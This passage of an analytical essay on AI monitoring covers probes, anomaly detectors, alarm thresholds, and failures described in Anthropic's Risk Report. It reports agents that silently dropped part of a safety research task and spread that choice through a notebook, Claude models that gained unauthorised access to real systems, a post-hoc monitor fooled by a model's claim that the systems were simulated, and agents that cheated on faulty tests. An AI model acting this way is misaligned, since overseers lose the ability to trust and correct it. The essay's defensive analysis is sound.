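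The 11.5% false alarm rate for harmless security conversations is imprecise, and the true rate could be from about 6% to 22%. Every false alarm rate the paper gives for these conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so the test set probably contained 61 of them.

Combining the two classifiers works better than using either alone. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the prompts with middling scores, about 8% of the total, to the language model. The combined error is lower than the language model's alone, although the error bars are wide.

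A probe can fail badly on inputs unlike its training examples. One simple probe in the same study, trained on short prompts, missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. It raised false alarms on only 0.5% of ordinary long prompts, so an operator who looked only at the alarm count would have thought it worked very well.

Newer probes perform better on some tasks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report a probe that caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the work of AI agents, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. They set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. Flagging 5% of ordinary traffic would produce far too many false alarms, but the rate there should be lower because they chose difficult harmless sessions for the test.

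*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes for falsehood with text monitors at a 1% false alarm rate. On one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, a probe flagged a larger share of the steps after sabotage began than Kimi K3 did by reading the text, a difference of 25 to 28 percentage points.

All these probes depend on labelled examples of the misbehaviour, and Alfano and colleagues used over a million labelled passages. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, investigated how few are enough. With one to ten examples of the target behaviour, their best probes did better when the training data also included hundreds or thousands of normal examples than when it included equal numbers of each. The extra normal examples raised the average AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers. Adding a few examples written by a language model helped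 about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse.

This narrows the gap between probes and anomaly detection, since a company that has found three cases of a new problem could start looking for more. But spam is an easy concept for a language model, so the results may not carry over to subtler misbehaviour. Anomaly detection is still the only option for a problem that nobody has seen before. Where examples exist, a trained probe seems the better choice, and a company could add any real problems that an anomaly detector finds to the probe's training set.

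### From a high AUROC to a usable alarm

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a good AUROC can be misleading. In one experiment, an AI agent read a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output, and a monitor then used the agent's activations to predict whether it would carry out the instruction. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases.

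If scores were normally distributed, as assumed for the quirky models, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 64% at a 5% false alarm rate. Part of the difference comes from how Gao counted. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case, which required a stricter threshold. That alone would not reduce detection to zero, so the highest scores must have belonged to safe attempts. AUROC gives little weight to these extremes because it averages over all pairs of cases. The estimates of 43% and 12% for the quirky models could be wrong in the same way.

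This result should be treated with caution because the test had only 38 harmful cases, just short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand. Gao also tested monitors that combined activations with visible information. One looked for high-stakes inputs. It had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of those inputs at the 5% setting. Another predicted whether a model would refuse a request. It had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72% of refusals at the same setting.

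Counting by task makes sense for an agent, because each false alarm interrupts the whole task. False alarms add up over repeated checks, as in daily drift tests. With a 5% false alarm rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten independent checks and 64% over twenty. At the 6.7% rate, a security engineer who sent Gemini 20 harmless questions in a day would have about a 75% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

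Setting a threshold also takes more harmless examples than one might expect. Suppose the operator uses the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases as the threshold. If the true false alarm rate there were above α, the chance of all *m* cases staying below it would be less than (1 − α)^*m*. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than α, the operator needs

*m* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

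Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of 5% requires 59 independent harmless cases, a rate of 1% requires 299, and a rate of one in 10,000 requires nearly 30,000. Another of Gao's experiments had only 23, too few to guarantee even a 10% rate, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao correctly declined to report this as a false alarm rate of zero.

### Raising the alarm before a robot fails

A monitor that reads activations can raise an alarm while the system is still working, before an error affects anyone. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) measured how early such alarms can come in robots that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor reads the activations of the model that controls the robot, reduced to 128 numbers, and the elapsed time. Unlike an anomaly detector, it learns from past successes and failures. After each attempt,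 it uses the outcome to update only its last layer.

The main test used ten long simulated tasks, during which the lighting, objects, camera position or robot's condition changed without notice. The monitor raised an alarm early, meaning before the time of the shortest successful attempt, in 48% of failing attempts, compared with 39% for a version that never updated. Its rate of early false alarms was also lower, at 7.3% compared with 9.0%.

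Failures were frequent in these simulations, so the alarms were far more useful than they would be for rare harm. If 40% of attempts fail, about 81% of the updating monitor's early alarms are real. An early alarm may still come too late to prevent the failure, for example if the robot has already knocked something over.

Jadhav and colleagues also tried retraining the monitor each time a drift test detected a change. On the tasks used for development, the test detected changes a median of 17 attempts late. On every set of tasks, this approach ranked failures less accurately than the monitor that was never updated, partly because retraining threw away useful experience.

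Mahalanobis distance from earlier successes did surprisingly well for a method that uses no examples of failure. Its AUROC of 0.805 on one of five test sets was the highest of the main methods, but it scored only 0.663 and 0.629 on two others. As with the quirky models, its accuracy depended heavily on the task.

On recordings of real robots, a change of task and model reduced the fixed monitor's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.54, while the updating monitor reached 0.66. These recordings can't show how often false alarms would occur in practice, because five attempts were too few to set a sensible threshold. Updating also made the monitor slightly worse when nothing had changed. It also requires finding out quickly and accurately whether each attempt succeeded, which is easy when a robot drops a cup but much harder when a chatbot gives bad advice.

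### Harmless novelty

A detector of unusual activations flags anything the trusted set did not cover, including new but harmless inputs. For example, a customer service model might start receiving questions about a product launched last week, or messages in a language missing from its trusted examples.

The quirky science questions are an extreme example because, by accident, over 99% of the answers were "true" in the easy set and over 99% were "false" in the hard test set. Nearly every test question therefore differed from the trusted ones, whichever way the model answered it. The best online detector on Mistral scored only 0.642.

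A moderate shift in scores can push the false alarm rate well above its target. Suppose an operator sets a threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on trusted examples, and new but harmless traffic then raises the average score by one standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the false alarm rate rises to 9%, and a shift of two standard deviations raises it to 37%. In Gao's agent experiment, thresholds intended for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases.

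An operator can reduce the problem by regularly adding recent harmless examples to the trusted set and recalculating the threshold. Someone has to check those examples first, because adding unchecked traffic would gradually make the detector classify whatever the model now does as normal.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second language model to reproduce the activations of the first on ordinary prompts, and flags inputs on which the two models' activations differ. A full language model should be able to imitate ordinary processing on many harmless inputs it has not seen, which a mean and a covariance matrix cannot do. If so, a new topic would cause a smaller difference than a hidden behaviour. Training the second model takes about as much work as a short round of fine-tuning, and the operator would presumably have to repeat it after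 each update to the first model.

### Harm that is normal for the model

No anomaly detector can find harm that the model produces by its usual process. The health risk score under-served Black patients, but it predicted costs in the same way for everyone, so the calculation for a Black patient would not have stood out. After OpenAI's April 2025 update, ChatGPT often flattered users. If the company had collected its trusted examples from the updated model, a detector would have treated flattery as normal and might have flagged a candid reply.

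The trusted set must therefore contain only examples where the model reached its answer in an acceptable way, and checking the answers does not ensure this. Suppose a model uses a faulty rule on 10% of questions, and the rule gives the right answer half the time. An operator who keeps only correct answers removes only half of these cases, so about 5% of the remaining examples still come from the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew which names went with which way of answering.

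Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of such contamination on an image classifier with a hidden trigger. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of their basic method fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Under the assumption of normally distributed scores, the share of anomalies caught at a 1% false alarm rate would fall from about 76% to 41%. Performance hardly changed when the trusted images contained a different trigger instead, so a few unrelated faults in the trusted set should have little effect.

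Operators could make the trusted set cleaner by choosing questions on which likely shortcuts give the wrong answer. In the addition task, these would be sums such as 12 + 14 = 36, which are wrong but count as correct under Bob's rule. Correct answers to such questions are much better evidence that the model used the right method. However, operators must guess what the faulty rule might be to choose these questions, so this approach offers little protection against shortcuts that nobody has imagined.

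## Safety monitors at Anthropic that failed without an alarm

A detector can also fail because the data never reach it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons requests checked none of the traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their replies. The company disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

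### One flag that stopped blocking and logging

The classifiers are supposed to block dangerous exchanges and log them for review. The contractor traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. To reviewers, the logs looked the same as if no contractor had asked a dangerous question.

The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to elicit dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmful or harmless purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very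 unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This conclusion is plausible, but the manual review tested only part of it. The review covered only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so it could find false alarms but not missed cases. It also included only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Even if none of those 30 showed misuse, as many as 34 of the 378 could have, at 95% confidence. Reading transcripts may not reveal intent either. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a would-be attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and that person's transcripts would have looked much like a colleague's.

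Neither The Next Web nor the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) explains how the company noticed the gap. In the same month, an outside tip revealed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. Investigating that flaw may have exposed the missing classifiers, but this is a guess. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its previous Risk Report, published in February while the gap was open. The company now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind.

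### Agents that stopped looking for new techniques

The Risk Report also describes a failure in which the logs were complete but nobody read them. Several Claude agents were looking for new techniques as part of a safety research task. They shared a notebook and submitted their results to an automatic scoring program. Researchers followed their progress mainly through scores and summaries.

One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was uneasy about the task. It stopped searching for new techniques, kept refining existing ones, and recorded this decision in the notebook. Later agents read the entry and did the same. The scores stayed normal, presumably because refined versions of old techniques scored well and no measure counted new ones. After three days, a person who thought progress was slow opened the notebook and found the explanation.

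The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that declining part of such a task may have been reasonable and that the agents should have been free to refuse openly. On this view, the main failure was in Anthropic's process. That seems fair, since the agents hid nothing. But Anthropic learned of the refusal only because the agents had written it down, and a future group of agents might not record theirs.

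The harm was minor, a few days of less useful research. A daily count of new techniques would probably have exposed the change sooner than the quality scores did, but to think of keeping that count, someone would have had to foresee that agents might do only the easier half of a task. Reading the notebook for a few minutes a day didn't require anyone to predict this.

### A search that missed an incident

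In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The tests used fictional targets, and the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

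The search began without an alarm. According to thezvi, events at OpenAI triggered it. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, listed questions the company had not fully answered, including whether it could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

An AI-driven search of transcripts missed a fourth incident, which occurred in January 2026. The incident was in a set of transcripts, overlooked by the search, in which Claude also had internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) explains that it relied on an AI-driven search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. Staff found the missing set in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

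Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

A retrospective audit therefore has a miss rate too. The first search missed one of the four incidents now known, or 25%, but with so few incidents the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. An audit can miss a case by not selecting the transcript or by misjudging it once selected. If each stage of a two-stage search catches 90% of the harmful cases that reach it, the whole search catches 81%.

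The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic would need to test the search on 29 known incidents, and find every one, to be 95% confident that it catches at least 90%. The four incidents are also alike, because they all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic could create a larger and more varied test by hiding altered copies of these transcripts among the 481 million.

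Auditors can also misinterpret what they find. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it had reached was simulated. Researchers later reran the models from points within the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. In the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions until it was unambiguous. Anthropic now regards the behaviour as misaligned and says it should not have inferred so much from what Claude had written.

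When Anthropic tested its current monitors on the main incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A newer monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's written claim that everything was simulated as true. A monitor can therefore fail to raise an alarm even when it is running and receives the right transcript.

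### Telling a quiet monitor from a dead one

Zero alarms can mean that nothing harmful happened or that no monitor was working. How much the silence reveals depends on how many alarms a working monitor would have raised. If it would raise λ alarms on average, at random and independently of one another, it stays silent with probability e^(−λ). If the monitor had a probability π of being dead beforehand, its probability of being dead after the silence is

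π / (π + (1 − π)e^(−λ)).

The table assumes that π is 1%.

| Alarms expected from a working monitor | Chance that a working monitor stays silent | Chance that a silent monitor is dead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 92% |

Anthropic's later scan gives a rough estimate of how many detections the contractor traffic should have produced. Sonnet 5 flagged 440 transcripts over eleven months, excluding those from the company's own teams, or about nine a week. At that rate, a working classifier would go a week without a detection about once in 11,000 weeks. An alarm for any such week could therefore have exposed the gap in May 2025, with almost no false alarms. Red-teaming probably comes in bursts, so it would be safer to wait for two or three weeks without a detection before raising the alarm.

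An ordinary control chart is poorly suited to detecting missing alarms. For random counts with an average below nine, the lower limit, set three standard deviations below the average, is negative, so even a count of zero doesn't trigger an alert. The operator needs a separate rule for an absence of alarms, and has to apply it to each source of traffic. If the classifier's alarms from Anthropic's public services had been counted in the same total, they would have hidden the missing nine a week. The contractor traffic also had no healthy period to use as a baseline, so the operator would have needed another source for the expected count, such as the schedule of red-teaming exercises.

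When real alarms are rare, it takes too long for silence to indicate a broken monitor. A source that should produce one alarm a month would have to stay silent for about seven months to reach the last row of the table. The operator can instead test the monitor with known positives, which are inputs it should flag. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends doing this regularly and treating any miss as a failure of the defence.

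That rule is too strict for a monitor that sometimes misses. If a working classifier catches 90% of test inputs, a single daily test would raise a false alarm every ten days on average. With three tests a day and an alarm only when the classifier misses all three, a false alarm would occur about once every 1,000 days, provided the misses are independent. The tests would still detect a monitor that had stopped working entirely within a day.

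Test inputs have to take the same route as the traffic they represent. A dangerous test request sent through Anthropic's public service would have triggered the classifier normally, even though the contractor traffic was going unchecked. Labelling test inputs is also risky, because a label can change how the system treats them, as the internal-use flag did. A separate list of what was sent and when is a better way to track them.

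Test documents also have to resemble the real ones closely. Anthropic had tried to exclude from its training data a published set of transcripts that showed a model behaving deceptively. Its filters relied partly on a canary string, a marker that identifies such material. But some people had copied the transcripts before the marker existed, and other filters were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. Anthropic discovered the problem while investigating odd behaviour in a recent model. The filters might have caught a test document containing the marker while still letting the unmarked copies through, so the operator should test with unmarked copies as well.

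### Logs that survive when blocking is off

A more direct check is to compare the number of exchanges the model servers handle with the number the classifier scores. The contractor platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day, so if the servers had kept their own count, it would have exceeded the classifier's by about 400,000 on the first day. This check works even without harmful traffic, and it should rarely raise a false alarm, because the two counts should match apart from short delays and traffic the company has deliberately exempted.

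This check works only if the count does not depend on the setting that controls blocking. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests having an independent service record each task before the system lets it proceed, then reconciling the two sets of records automatically. The count should come from the servers that run the models, since every exchange passes through them. A list of monitored platforms would be less reliable because it can omit some, as Anthropic's February assessment omitted the feedback platforms.

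Independent logs also help staff investigate a failure afterwards. In another case from the Risk Report, an agent outside the company's routine monitoring deleted many other jobs on a computing cluster. The failure was obvious enough for staff to find and stop it, but some of the agent's logs were missing, so they could not establish exactly why it had deleted the jobs. By contrast, Anthropic still had the raw text of the contractor conversations to search eleven months later.

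Matching counts confirm that a classifier ran but don't show whether it can recognise harm. A faulty classifier that scores every exchange as harmless would pass this check every day, and the fault would show up only when somebody tested it with an exchange known to be harmful.

### Reading records that nobody flagged

Known positives test for harms that the operator has thought of. Reading randomly chosen records can turn up others, but most monitoring programmes direct people to cases that a filter has selected. Anthropic monitors its own staff's AI use this way, according to a passage quoted by thezvi. Language models review the traffic, a second stage removes common false positives, and researchers read about 50 of the most concerning records a week.

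According to thezvi, the second stage cut false positives about 185-fold but in two cases also lost most of the true positives. For example, the first stage might flag 10 harmful records and 10,000 harmless ones, and the second might keep 4 of the harmful ones and 54 of the harmless ones. Researchers could then read nearly everything that remains, and 7% of it would be harmful, compared with 0.1% before. This is a good use of their time, but they would learn nothing from the weekly reading about the six harmful records that the filter discarded.

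Some traffic is unlikely to reach even the first stage. Anthropic examines only 0.2% of one category of internal requests. If a problem occurs in 100 of those requests, there is an 18% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. A lack of alerts from that category is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when every monitor works perfectly. thezvi objects that some steps have no chance of review at all, and proposes giving every output at least a small random chance of it.

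People could also read a random sample of the records that the filters did not flag. A sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including a problem that affects 1% of traffic, and a 0.5% chance of including one that affects one record in 10,000. Random reading is good for finding common problems that nobody has defined, such as the agents' change of task. For rare and well-defined harms, the same hours would be better used on known positives.

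### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reading the agents' submissions one at a time might not have revealed the notebook problem, because it is normal for an agent to improve an existing technique. The pattern was in the order of the submissions. Suppose 6 of 10 agents proposed something new before a notebook entry, and none of 10 did afterward. If the entry had no effect, all six proposals would fall before it by chance only about one time in 185.

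*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

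Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated if they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% if they had seen only honest work. Because Vaid also planted identical cheats and changed only the label, the effect cannot be due to some agents having harder problems. A company that tested this model's agents only individually would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in a team.

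In one experiment, an AI reviewer caught nearly all the cheats but did not stop them from spreading. It rejected 171 of 172, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated. The reviewer's detection rate of over 99% would have looked excellent on a chart even as the cheating spread. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

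One larger experiment used twelve networks of 256 agents, and every agent could see six neighbours' code. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

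These rates suggest that, once a monitor has flagged one agent, reading its neighbours' transcripts would work better than reading transcripts at random. If each of its six neighbours cheated independently at the 44% rate, at least one would cheat about 97% of the time, compared with about 11% for six agents without a cheating neighbour. Following the links between agents could expose an outbreak from a single alarm, while random reading would probably find it only after it had spread.

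In Vaid's own checks, a program flagged suspected cheats, and readers who did not know the experimental conditions then examined all the flagged submissions plus a random 10% of the rest, a step that the review of contractor traffic apparently lacked. Only 78% of the flags were correct in the first experiment, but after a revision at least 99.4% were correct in the next six. The readers were themselves language models, so they could have shared some of the program's blind spots.

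How much cheating spreads also depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The results do not show how often cheating starts to spread in ordinary use, because every task involved programming with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

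In a live system, a cluster of similar behaviour can be a false alarm. Agents that share a notebook usually share a task as well, and a badly designed task could lead all of them to cheat or refuse without influencing each other. An operator can distinguish the two causes by rerunning the task without the suspect notebook entry. If the new agents keep proposing new techniques, the entry was probably the cause, but if they also stop, the task is the more likely cause.
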